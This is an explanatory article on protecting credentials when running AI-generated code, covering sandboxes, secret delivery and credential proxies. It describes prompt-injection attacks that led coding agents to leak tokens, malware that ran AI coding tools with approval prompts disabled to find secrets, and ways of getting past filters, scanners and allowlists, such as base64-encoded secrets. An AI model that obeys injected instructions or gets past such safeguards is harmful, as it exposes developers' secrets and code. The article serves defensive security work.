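# Secret injection and sandboxing for running AI-generated code

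## Why generated code is treated as untrusted, and what it needs

Secret injection and sandboxing are two ways to safely run code that a language model has written. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, write, run and contact. With secret injection, a trusted program outside the sandbox adds the real password or key to each outgoing request, so the code that made the request never holds it. The more familiar practice, secret delivery, gives the real value to the running program.

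A secret here is any value that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password, a private key or an API key (a string that identifies a program's owner to an online service). Many secrets are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them, including someone who stole them.

An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it run commands and call services. It writes a command, runs it, reads the result and writes the next one, often with nobody checking in between. Generated code means any program or shell command that the model writes, and any other programs these start. The definition includes those other programs because a one-line command to install a package may run third-party code that neither the developer nor the model has looked at.

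### The running task and its credentials

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private repository, a routine job that requires five credentials. The agent fetches the code, edits it, and installs a private package the project depends on. It then runs the test suite, which calls a payment company's API in test mode, where no real money moves, and pushes the fix to a new branch for a person to review.

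| Credential | What it authorises | Step that uses it | Program that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Requests to the language model, at the account holder's expense | Every step | The agent's own software |
| Repository read token | Reading the private code and its history | Fetching the code | Git |
| Package registry token | Downloading the organisation's private packages | Installing the package | The package manager |
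| Payment test key | Creating and reading test payments | Running the tests | The test suite |
| Repository write token | Adding commits and branches | Pushing the fix | Git |

The generated code never needs the model API key, and it needs each of the other four credentials only during one step. Developers commonly grant more access than the table calls for. They use one token for both reading and writing, and its scope (the set of actions and resources that a credential authorises) often includes every repository they can reach. Attackers also look for these credentials. A stealer that attackers planted in packages from MemTensor collected cloud, registry and source-code credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026).

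### What is trusted

The task involves the model, the harness, the generated code and the remote services. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that carries out the model's commands and applies permissions.

Nobody should rely on the model to guard a secret. A rule such as "never reveal the token" reaches it as text, alongside all the other text it is working on, and may or may not prevail. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, conclude that a model cannot serve as an enforcement point, however one instructs it. (They work for Corvic AI, which sells the credential vault that their paper tests, but this conclusion does not depend on the product.)

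NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* explains that generated code should be treated as untrusted because the model follows instructions from input that nobody has vetted. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, examined an analytics tool that turned plain-language questions into Python and ran it. PandasAI, the library behind the tool, first filtered the Python for dangerous operations, but the libraries it permitted gave access to others it did not permit, so the team could run its own commands on the machine. PandasAI's maintainers responded by adding a model-based safety check, which NVIDIA considers open to the same kind of evasion, and an extension that runs the code in a container. Filtering still catches careless mistakes, but it cannot be the only safeguard.

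The harness is trusted only if the generated code cannot alter it. In Anthropic's guidance on deploying Claude Code, its coding agent, every isolated configuration puts the harness inside the boundary with the commands it runs. A harness there can ask for approval or refuse a command, but firm guarantees have to come from outside the boundary. Attackers already target harnesses. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 malicious packages that edited the configuration of several coding assistants, adding a rogue tool server that fed them hidden instructions.

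The developer trusts remote services to check credentials and enforce each credential's scope, but does not trust the content they return. For example, even a reputable repository host may serve a bug report written by anyone with an account.

### Three ways the code goes wrong

A model can cause harm by mistake, without any attacker. An agent might misread its task and push to the main branch, or print every environment variable into a log while debugging. A mistake can also let an attacker in. In February 2026, a commit to an autonomous trading agent added a package that posed as a validation tool and stole secrets. Anthropic's Claude Opus reportedly co-authored the commit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets*. The co-author line does not establish whether the person or the model chose the package, but researchers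 at the security firm ReversingLabs, who traced more than 60 packages to the same campaign, noted that attackers now shape malicious packages to appeal to coding assistants.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them. In the running task, the attacker could hide them in the bug report, a README file or the output of a test. Liu (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, attributes the weakness to the fact that the developer's instructions and the attacker's arrive in one stream, and current assistants cannot reliably tell them apart. The commands the assistant then runs have the developer's privileges.

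Hidden instructions do not always succeed. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on build pipelines that use agents, found that leading models increasingly resist direct instructions in the description of a proposed change or a bug report, but three of its five attacks of that type still worked. One of the three took a repository token that the pipeline had left in a file among the fetched code. It succeeded against a workflow built on OpenAI's Codex and failed against one built on Claude. A workflow built on Google's Gemini was not at risk from this attack because its checkout step did not save the token to disk.

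Those last two outcomes look alike, but the Gemini workflow had stronger protection. It contained nothing to steal, whereas the Claude workflow was safe because of how the model behaved on that occasion. A single setting fixes the problem by stopping the checkout step from saving the token, though *GitInject* cautions that this doesn't prevent other forms of credential theft.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. According to its *prompt injection is not sql injection*, current defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that NCSC advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and reconsidering the use of a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining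 risk.

A model may make no mistakes and still install a malicious package, because the project calls for it. In October 2026, a version of the tensorlake package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, carried a worm that harvests credentials and can republish infected packages, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026).

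Many such packages act at installation, through scripts that the package manager runs automatically. A team can switch those scripts off, but this protects only the installation step. The package described in The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) avoided installation scripts and kept its loader in the code that runs when a program uses the package. In the example task, that happens during the tests, when the payment key is in use.

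A bad command looks much the same from outside whether it came from a mistake, a hidden instruction or a hostile package. So it is sensible to plan as though an attacker wrote all of the code, while expecting most of it to be harmless.

### From a stored secret to actual harm

Kenney and colleagues divide the path from secret to harm into five stages. The repository write token can serve as the example.

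1. *Introduction.* The token enters the agent's surroundings. The developer pastes it into the chat, or stores it in a configuration file that the harness loads.
2. *Copying.* The token spreads to the conversation history, the logs, the agent's long-term memory, the scripts it writes and the error message from a failed push. Many of these places exist to retain things.
3. *Trigger.* Something calls for the token's disclosure or misuse. The paper lists prompt injection, extraction of the model's standing instructions, a malicious reply from a tool and plain model error. A hostile package belongs on the list too, and it needs no cooperation from the model.
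4. *Use.* Someone acts with the token. Its scope decides whether the damage is one stray branch or every repository in the organisation.
5. *Later replay.* A copy of the token works from another machine, days or months after the agent has finished.

Replaying leaked credentials has caused damage. In May 2026, attackers used GitHub credentials leaked from a developer's compromised machine to plant a malicious commit in the repository of Nx, a set of build tools. A tampered release of the Nx editor extension, which had more than 2.2 million installations, then fetched a credential stealer from that commit. According to The Hacker News' *Compromised Nx Console 18.95.0 Targeted VS Code Developers with Credential Stealer* (2026), the exposure lasted eleven minutes. The maintainers acknowledged that a few users were compromised.

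Kenney and colleagues argue that keeping the secret away from both the model and the code eliminates introduction and copying by design, but leaves use and replay unsolved. They are plainly right about use, since an agent that holds no token can still ask for a destructive operation that the token permits. Their case on replay is weaker, because a thief needs a copy of the token, and fewer copies mean fewer thefts. Their own rating for replay of long-lived tokens falls from 20 to 8 on a scale where 25 is worst. The ratings are judgements by a vendor's staff, not measurements, but the direction is hard to dispute. A token that leaks from somewhere else and has no expiry date can still be replayed.

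Any mechanism for handling secrets or confining code breaks this chain at some point, and four questions show where.

If generated code can read a secret, it may send a copy outside the sandbox. Destroying the sandbox afterwards doesn't delete that copy, so the only remedy is to revoke the secret and issue a new one.

Code can use a secret without being able to read it. If it sends its requests through a credential proxy, the trusted intermediary that injects the secret, it can push a branch without ever seeing the token, but it can also push the wrong branch.

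*Where can the code send data?* Egress is traffic leaving the sandbox, and exfiltration is moving data out to a party who should not have it. Besides secrets, the private source code is worth stealing, and the agent has to read it to fix the bug.

Files, background processes and unexpired tokens may all outlast the task. The malware that Help Net Security described waited 48 to 96 hours before searching more thoroughly for secrets. A disposable sandbox would have been gone by then, but the malware skipped the wait when it detected an automated build environment. It also installed a Git hook, a script that Git runs on certain events, so that it could run again whenever the developer resumed work on the project.

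When an agent runs under a developer's ordinary account on a laptop, with the tokens in environment variables, the code it generates can read those tokens, send them anywhere on the internet, and access everything the developer's account can.

### Three older ideas

In the 1970s, the builders of shared computers had to run untrusted programs alongside other users' data. Sandboxing and secret injection are still based on three of their ideas.

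One of them is least privilege, a design principle from Saltzer and Schroeder, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) quotes the principle as saying that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. The principle applies whether or not there is malice, which suits a setting where the cause of a bad command is often unclear. For the running task, the read token should cover only one repository, and the write token should not be able to delete anything or alter the main branch. The test suite should not be able to reach either token.

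Least privilege limits how much authority a program has, but someone who lacks that authority may still induce the program to use it on their behalf. A program misused this way is called a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler put debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

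Hardy does not blame the compiler's code, which had been correct when its programmers wrote it. The compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and it had no way to state which of them it was relying on when it opened a file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two. That soon proved inadequate, because some programs needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a named object. With capabilities, the user hands the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and a user who has no ticket for the billing file cannot direct anything there. (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave the problem its first formal definition,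 and proved that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.)

The agent in the running task is in the same position as the compiler. Its authority to push comes from the developer, but some of the text that steers it comes from whoever filed the bug report. Programmers could fix the Tymshare compiler by making it name its authority for each file, but NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A model that does not separate the developer's words from a stranger's cannot dependably identify whose request it is carrying out. Software outside the model has to enforce that separation, for instance by restricting the push to one repository and one branch before the agent reads anything.

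The third idea concerns leaks. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that none of it reaches the program's owner. Unlike wrong results, a leak generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

Lampson sorts the ways a program can leak data into three groups. Storage channels are files and other records that the program can write and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, in which the program's owner could encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on the machine's speed, were never meant to carry information. Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would be sufficient, but Lampson dismisses it as impractical. He also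 requires that the program keep no memory between calls, an early form of the question of what survives a run.

The running task cannot be totally isolated either, because three of its steps require talking to a remote service. Its most awkward channel is the pushed branch, which is a legitimate output. Like the bill in Lampson's example, the branch can leak data, but it has room for far more than a few bits. Lampson proposed that the customer should determine what goes into such channels. That is feasible for a bill, because the customer can calculate the amount from published prices, but nobody can calculate a bug fix in advance. A team can choose who can read the branch and review its contents, but it cannot close the channel and still get the fix.

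### Why neither control is enough alone

Suppose the team isolates the task carefully but neglects the credentials. It runs the task in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few emulated devices, and sets the four tokens as environment variables inside it. An allowlist blocks connections to every destination except the repository host, the package registry and the payment API. This setup protects the developer's laptop well, but a hostile package that runs during the tests can still read the tokens, just as the tests do.

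The allowlist gives less protection than it appears to. *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a May 2026 campaign in which the malware's fallback was to commit stolen data to the attackers' own repositories through GitHub's API, using stolen GitHub tokens. If the private repository in the running task is on GitHub, the allowlist has to admit GitHub, which can leave this route open.

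Now suppose the reverse, where a credential proxy holds the tokens and the generated code receives none, but there is no sandbox and both run under the developer's account on the same laptop. The code can still open the file from which the proxy loads its tokens, along with the developer's SSH keys and anything else that account can read. It may also be able to read the proxy's memory. Attackers did roughly that in the same campaign when they extracted an identity token from the memory of the process running TanStack's build job. TanStack said that no npm token was stolen, but the identity token was enough to obtain a short-lived publishing token, and the incident affected 84 versions of 42 packages. The malicious versions carried valid provenance records, which are signed statements of where and how a package was built, because TanStack's own release pipeline had published them.

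If the proxy runs outside a sound sandbox, the code can't read the tokens or send them elsewhere. It can still push, and it can still send data to the hosts it is allowed to contact. This residual risk, the harm that remains possible when a control works as designed, depends mostly on the tokens' scope. Kenney and colleagues rated an over-privileged connection at 20 before their vault was in place and at 15 afterwards, the smallest proportional improvement among the eight threats they scored. The proxy will attach an administrator's token in the same way as a narrowly scoped one. A write token that can only create branches in one repository limits a bad push to something a reviewer can reject.

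## Secrets handed to the running program

Most software gets its credentials through secret delivery, which means the running program is handed the secret itself. Nearly every existing tool works this way without modification, so developers tend to do the same for agents. But operating systems control access by account and process, so a hostile package gets the same access as the test suite that loads it.

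Five forms of delivery are common, and they differ in who else can read the value and for how long.

| Form of delivery | Who can read the value | For how long | Where copies tend to end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The program, its child processes, and usually other processes under the same account | Until the last process holding it exits | Debugging output, crash reports, the model's context |
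| Mounted file | Any process whose account may open the file | Until someone deletes or unmounts it | Backups, cached disk images, commits, the model's context |
| Fetch from a vault | The program that fetches it, and any other code that can use the same vault login | While it stays in memory, though the login may last longer | Child processes, crash reports |
| Cloud role | Any code that can reach the metadata service | Usually hours for each credential, with replacements on request | Client libraries' caches, logs |
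| Set-up-only secret | The set-up script and every program it starts | Until set-up ends | Configuration files, cached containers |

### Environment variables and files

An environment variable is a named piece of text that the operating system attaches to a process. A new process normally receives a copy of its parent's variables. If the developer starts the agent with all four tokens set, Git, the package manager and the test suite each receive all four, and so does any script they launch. On Linux, other processes under the same account can usually read a process's variables through a file the kernel provides for each process.

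A harness can filter the environment variables it passes to the commands it runs. *Codex CLI Secrets Defence* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a configuration for OpenAI's command-line coding agent that withholds the model API keys, which generated code never needs. It passes on every other variable, because a test suite may need one that holds a database address. But this means every command still receives all the other credentials, so a package manager would receive a payment service's key.

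Filtering secrets out of a child process's environment doesn't remove them from the parent process. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that GitHub's Copilot agent removed sensitive variables from the shell in which it ran commands, but researchers read them from the process that had opened the shell. To prevent this, a team has to run the harness under a different account from the generated code, or keep the secret off the machine.

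Some copies are accidental. A crashing program may write its memory to disk, and some error-reporting tools attach the program's environment variables to each report. If a command prints a variable, the harness passes the output back to the model. The value is then part of the conversation, which the harness typically resends to the model's provider with every later request.

A mounted file keeps the secret's value out of the inherited environment, and a container platform can restrict the file to one account. That restriction achieves little when generated code runs under the same account as the program that needs the file. On a laptop, the file is usually `.env`, a plain-text list of settings in the project folder. *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories*, published by Docker, which sells a sandbox for agents, describes how a key gets from `.env` into published code. An agent connecting an API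 opens the file to find the key's name and also reads its value, which can then end up in a configuration file, a test or a commit.

Harnesses create such files too. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the harness saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of this file, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. Claude Code tells Git on the developer's machine to ignore the file, but this instruction isn't copied to other machines with the project, and it has no effect if the file has already been committed. Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts and agents' memory files.

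### Vaults and cloud roles

A vault is a service that stores encrypted secrets and releases them to clients that log in. If a program fetches its secrets from a vault when it starts, the project doesn't need to keep them in a plain-text file, and a team can replace a value in one place. But the program needs a credential to log in to the vault, and the fetched secret still ends up in the program's memory or environment. Vaughan describes agent-env, a tool that decrypts a file of secrets and starts a program with the values in its environment, which is secret delivery, although he calls it injection.

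Vendors' claims about vaults are often narrower than they sound. In May 2026, the password-manager company 1Password released an integration for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its chief technology officer told BetaKit (*OpenAI partners with 1Password to secure coding agent Codex*) that the integration mounts credentials in memory and never exposes them in plain text to the model. This assurance covers only the model, and the program that receives the credential can still read it.

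A team can attach a role, which is a set of permissions, to a cloud machine. Programs on the machine can then request temporary credentials from a metadata service at an internal network address. The credentials expire, which limits how long a stolen copy can be used, but the service generally issues them to any program that can reach it.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents on Amazon Web Services (AWS), follows this pattern. It runs each agent or code session in a microVM and provides the role's credentials through a metadata service inside it, according to BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation*. AgentCore has a network mode that cuts a session off from the public internet, but the code can still reach the metadata service. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* argues that this mode does not sufficiently protect the role's credentials.

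Two flaws in AgentCore's software development kit (SDK), the library for building on the platform, put those credentials at risk in 2026. Both were in a function that builds the command for installing Python packages in the sandbox. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), the function checked package names against an incomplete blocklist, so a crafted name could change what the command did. AWS replaced the blocklist with a stricter rule in version 1.6.1, but researchers at the security company BeyondTrust got past that as well. AWS fixed this second flaw, CVE-2026-16796, in version 1.18.1.

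The researchers used the first flaw to read a role's temporary credentials, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The microVM's isolation held but did not protect the credentials, because they were available inside it. Exposure required a vulnerable SDK, a role attached to the sandbox, and package names that an attacker could influence. Those names could come from a dependency file in an untrusted repository, which an agent handles routinely. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises customers who cannot upgrade not to pass model-generated names to the function. BeyondTrust advises attaching no role where the code needs no access to AWS and a narrow one where it does, which would also help against undiscovered flaws.

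### Secrets present only during set-up

In the running task, the repository read token and the registry token are needed only until the code and packages are in place, so a team can give them to a set-up script and remove them before the agent starts.

OpenAI's Codex cloud, which runs coding tasks on OpenAI's servers, makes secrets available only during set-up, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments* as of mid-2026. The service creates a container, fetches the repository and runs the set-up script, which can read the secrets and use the internet. Codex removes the secrets before the agent's phase, during which internet access is off by default. Ordinary environment variables last for the whole task, so the agent can read any key that a developer enters as a variable instead of a secret.

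Removing the secret does not remove copies that the script has made. In the forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, one user describes a script that writes a GitHub token into Git's global configuration file so that it can download private dependencies. The token remains in that file after the variable is gone. OpenAI also suggests using a shell start-up file for variables that should carry over into the agent's phase, and a secret written there carries over too.

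Secrets that a set-up script leaves behind can spread beyond one task, because Codex caches the container's state after set-up for up to 12 hours. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares the cache, so a token left by one developer's script could be readable in a colleague's task. Codex discards the cache if someone changes the configured secrets, but it is safer for the script to delete its copies of the secrets before it finishes.

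By October 2026, Codex cloud had reusable environments, according to CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026). A user prepares and publishes an environment once, and every new task starts in its own workspace built from the published version. This makes a clean set-up more important, because a token left in the published files could reach every later task.

Untrusted code can also run during set-up. Packages' installation scripts run while the registry token is available, unless the team has switched them off. In March 2026, TechRadar's *Security experts discover critical flaw in OpenAI's Codex* described a flaw in how Codex handled a value in a task request. An attacker who controlled that value could run commands while Codex prepared the environment, and BeyondTrust's researchers obtained GitHub tokens this way. OpenAI fixed the input handling. It also reduced the tokens' scope and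 lifetime so that a similar flaw would expose less.

Providing secrets only during set-up does not help with credentials the agent needs while it works. The tests need the payment key, so in Codex cloud it would have to be an ordinary environment variable. The agent does not need the write token, because Codex shows the finished changes to the user, who can then open a pull request (a proposal to merge them).

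### Why masking secrets in output fails

Many build systems search their logs for known secrets and replace each one with asterisks. This catches accidental leaks, such as a token in the error message from a failed push. But the search only finds a secret in the exact form the system was given.

Suppose the secret is `blue-kite-42`. Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters, turns it into `Ymx1ZS1raXRlLTQy`, which anyone can convert back. A program could also print half of the secret on one line and half on another, and neither half would match a search for the whole secret. The build system could also search for the base64 version, but a string can be reversibly rewritten in endless ways, and the attacker can choose one that the system doesn't search for.

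Other scanners look for the typical format of a key, such as a provider's prefix followed by a long random string. Apiiro found that two popular scanners mostly miss passwords typed into commands, because the passwords look like ordinary words. Re-encoding a secret defeats this method too. In the Copilot case, encoded secrets got past GitHub's scanner and left in an ordinary Git push, which the firewall allowed.

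### The s1ngularity attack

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, the set of build tools whose editor extension was targeted in the 2026 attack described earlier. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, that the attackers exploited a flaw in an automated workflow to run their own script inside the publishing workflow. That workflow had been given the npm publishing token, which allowed them to publish the packages. The malicious packages stayed on npm for four hours. Nx has since stopped using npm tokens for publishing.

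The packages ran a script at installation that searched for tokens, SSH keys, `.env` files and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for the AI coding tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the developer's machine, started them with their approval prompts switched off, and asked them to list files likely to contain secrets. The malware then uploaded what it found to public repositories it created in the victims' GitHub accounts.

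It is unclear how much the AI tools contributed. *s1ngularity* (2025), by the security company Wiz, reports that they succeeded in hundreds of cases, though safeguards sometimes intervened. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) found that only 95 of 366 targeted systems had produced the requested list. GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, attributes the low number to refusals by the tools. Some did refuse explicitly, but others may have failed for reasons such as an expired login. A refusal did not necessarily protect the developer, because the malware also ran its own search.

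GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of the public repositories, and about half of the secrets still worked when it checked. GitHub disabled the repositories after roughly eight hours, which Wiz considers long enough for the attackers and others to have downloaded them.

On 28 August, attackers began using the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 5,500 of these repositories and GitGuardian counted 10,767, so the scale is uncertain. GitGuardian found 82,901 further secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid. Many of the affected organisations had probably never stored those secrets on the infected machines, but a GitHub token that could change a repository's visibility was enough to expose them.

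### How common leaks are

GitGuardian, a vendor, also publishes annual counts. Kenney and colleagues point out that such figures depend on what the company's detectors cover, how it removes duplicates and how it checks validity.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, up 34% from the previous year. Public commits grew by 43% over the same period, so new secrets per commit fell slightly. The company also found 24,008 distinct secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 were valid. It partly blames set-up guides that tell users to put keys directly in these files.

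Commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets 3.2% of the time, against 1.5% for all public commits. The people and projects that use Claude Code may differ from the average, so this difference does not show that the assistant doubled the risk. GitGuardian itself notes that developers decide what to accept and can override warnings.

GitGuardian analysed data that Shai-Hulud 2, a later npm worm, stole from 6,943 machines. It found 33,185 distinct secrets in 294,842 places, an average of about nine places each. Of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026, so owners are evidently slow to revoke secrets even after a leak.

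### Agents in build pipelines

A continuous integration (CI) pipeline builds and tests software automatically when someone proposes a change. Teams now put agents in these pipelines to review changes and sort bug reports. Such an agent may read text from strangers, have access to delivered secrets and publish its output without a person checking in between. *GitInject* tested this setting experimentally, and in 2026 other researchers found similar weaknesses in vendors' own products.

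In April, Techzine reported that the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University had got three agents, from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, to disclose API keys or access tokens in comments or commits. Anthropic rated the severity of the flaw in its product at 9.4 out of 10. GitHub's agent was protected by filtered variables, a secret scanner and a firewall, but Guan got past all three. GitHub has since announced plans for more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall on outbound traffic from its pipelines.

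Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds agents for security testing, found further flaws in pipeline agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Anthropic fixed each problem he reported, but each time he found another route to the secrets. Meged attributes this to harnesses making decisions that are reasonable separately but unsafe together. A harness may approve a command because it only reads data, then publish the result because publishing is the default. He recommends checking again when a later step uses the output. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that all three vendors have issued fixes, but that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

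An agent can also leak data without revealing a credential. Levi's *GitLost* describes a flaw in GitHub's Agentic Workflows that let an outsider extract data from an organisation's private repositories by posting a bug report in one of its public ones. The attack relied on the agent's permission to read the private repositories, so hiding its token would not have helped.

### When delivery is still reasonable

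It is acceptable to give the running program a secret that a thief could do little with, such as the payment test key. The team should still check that the test account contains no real customer data, and should pass the key only to the command that runs the tests.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction for agents that run in a customer's own environment. It warns that generated code can read the key OpenAI supplies for that environment, but that key can only connect environments. It tells customers to keep credentials for other companies' services and their more powerful application key outside the environment, and to use a credential broker (its term for a credential proxy) "where possible".

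Keeping a secret out of the running program isn't always possible. Many credential proxies handle only web requests, while a database client may use its own protocol and need the password to compute a reply to the server's challenge. A proxy that only adds a header to web requests cannot compute that reply. Unless the team has a proxy built for the database's protocol, the program has to hold the password. For tests, the team can often avoid exposing a real password by running a temporary database inside the sandbox, with invented data and a password that gives access to nothing else.

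If the program must hold a more valuable secret, the team should give it to a single process just before use, with a narrow scope and an early expiry, and revoke it after the run. A read-only registry token can meet those conditions if installation scripts are disabled and the set-up script leaves no copy. The repository write token is a poor choice even under those conditions, because a thief could use a copy to alter the code before the token expires.

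## Adding the secret outside the sandbox

A credential proxy keeps the real secrets outside the sandbox and adds them to requests as they leave. Anthropic recommends one for Claude Code, partly because it can also log every request and block any to hosts that aren't on an allowlist.

The difficult part is deciding which requests should get a secret. A proxy that added the payment key to every request would send the key to any server the code contacted. Destination binding prevents this by restricting each secret to named hosts.

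### One request, step by step

Suppose the payment company's API is at `api.payments.example`. The test suite expects a key in its settings, so the team puts a placeholder there, a worthless string that stands for the secret inside the sandbox. To create a test payment of €5, the suite sends this request:

```
POST /v1/payments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed
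Content-Length: 23

amount=500&currency=eur
```

The payment company receives this one:

```
POST /v1/payments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer test_9fK2vLq7Xw
Content-Length: 23

amount=500&currency=eur
```

Only the `Authorization` header has changed. Products differ in detail, but a careful proxy does the following in between.

1. It identifies the sandbox from the channel the request came through, such as a socket that serves this sandbox alone. A name inside the request would prove nothing, because generated code could write any name there. This sandbox may use the payment test key.
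2. It reads the destination. An HTTPS request can name its host in the instruction to the proxy, in the opening of the encrypted connection and in the `Host` header. All of these have to agree, or the proxy might approve one host while another receives the request.
3. It checks the destination binding. The test key may go only to `api.payments.example`, and the whole name has to match. For any other host, the proxy refuses the request or forwards it without the key.
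4. It connects to the server and verifies the server's certificate, which shows that the server is entitled to use that name. Without this check, anyone who could divert the connection would receive the key.
5. It removes any authentication that the code supplied, which here is only the placeholder. A hostile package might have supplied an attacker's key instead, in order to send data to the attacker's account at the same company.
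6. It looks up the test key and writes it into the header in the format the payment company expects.
7. It forwards the request over the connection it has just verified.
8. If the server replies with a redirect to another address, the proxy passes the redirect back to the test suite. The suite's next request then goes through every check again. A proxy that follows redirects itself has to repeat the checks for each new address.
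9. It searches the response for the test key and puts the placeholder back in its place.
10. It logs the time, the sandbox, the host, the action and the name of the key, but never the key's value. Kenney and colleagues advise keeping authorisation headers, cookies, secrets in web addresses and signed web addresses out of logs.

A server can also direct a client to send a credential elsewhere without using a redirect. For example, a container registry, which stores packaged software images, may respond to a request by naming a separate address where the client should log in. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs, with a credential proxy on the developer's machine. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy accepts only login addresses on the registry's own host and a few built-in exceptions. The developer has to configure any other address, which must use HTTPS and match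 the configured host and path exactly.

### Three designs

The proxy has to receive the program's requests and determine where to add the secret. Developers commonly arrange this in three ways, which a single proxy can combine.

The developer can change the program's base address, the setting that tells it where to find the API, so that it points to the proxy. The program sends the proxy an unencrypted request, and the proxy adds the key and opens an encrypted connection to the real API. This method suits the model API key, because the harness can work inside the sandbox without holding the key. Anthropic supports it for Claude Code's requests to the model, but the setting covers only those requests, and many other programs have no such setting. Responses may also contain full web addresses, such as a link to the next page of results. A program that follows the link contacts the real API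 directly, without a key, and the request fails.

With header overwriting, the program sends its request to the API's usual address, and the proxy intercepts it and replaces the authentication header, whatever the program wrote there. Docker Sandboxes does this for its built-in services. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable that would normally hold the secret can contain any text, and is needed only because some programs will not start without it.

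A proxy that overwrites the token in each request makes it harder for code to use someone else's token. The TanStack malware, for example, could send data out with stolen GitHub tokens. The proxy would have replaced those tokens with the developer's own, which, if narrowly scoped, could not have written to the attackers' repositories.

A simple overwriting rule allows only one secret per host, but the running task uses separate read and write tokens for the same repository host. The proxy therefore needs another way to choose between them, such as by the stage of the task. Docker Sandboxes, for example, can limit a credential to the installation stage. Its proxy stops adding secrets to requests for the credential's host before the agent starts, unless the agent also needs a credential there.

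In placeholder substitution, each secret has its own placeholder, which the program writes wherever the secret would normally go. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the secret if the request is going to the right destination. Two tokens for the same host can each have a placeholder, but the code then chooses which one to use. If one token allows writes, the proxy should therefore accept its placeholder only when a push is due.

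Docker offers substitution as an experimental feature, and its documentation uses private GitHub packages as an example. Docker's built-in GitHub service does not cover the package registry's host, so the developer registers a separate secret for that host. The sandbox gets a random placeholder in an environment variable, and npm's configuration file refers to that variable. When npm contacts the registry, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token. The example uses the token from the developer's GitHub command-line login, but a token that can only read packages would be safer because the login token may also allow changes to code.

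A proxy that searches for a placeholder can miss it if it has been encoded. Git, for instance, usually joins the username and token and encodes them in base64 before sending them over HTTPS, so the proxy has to decode the header first. Substitution also doesn't block other credentials, so an attacker's token would pass through unless the proxy rejected any authentication without a known placeholder.

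| Design | What the program needs | Must the proxy decrypt HTTPS? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed base address | A setting for the API's address | No | Works for one service at a time, and full web addresses in responses bypass it |
| Header overwriting | Often a dummy value, so that it will start | Yes | Needs an extra rule when one host takes several secrets |
| Placeholder substitution | The right placeholder in its settings | Yes | Can miss encoded placeholders, and may let other credentials through |

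Overwriting is the better default because the code cannot choose which secret the proxy uses. Substitution is useful when a program needs several secrets for one host or checks the format of its key at startup.

### Reading encrypted requests

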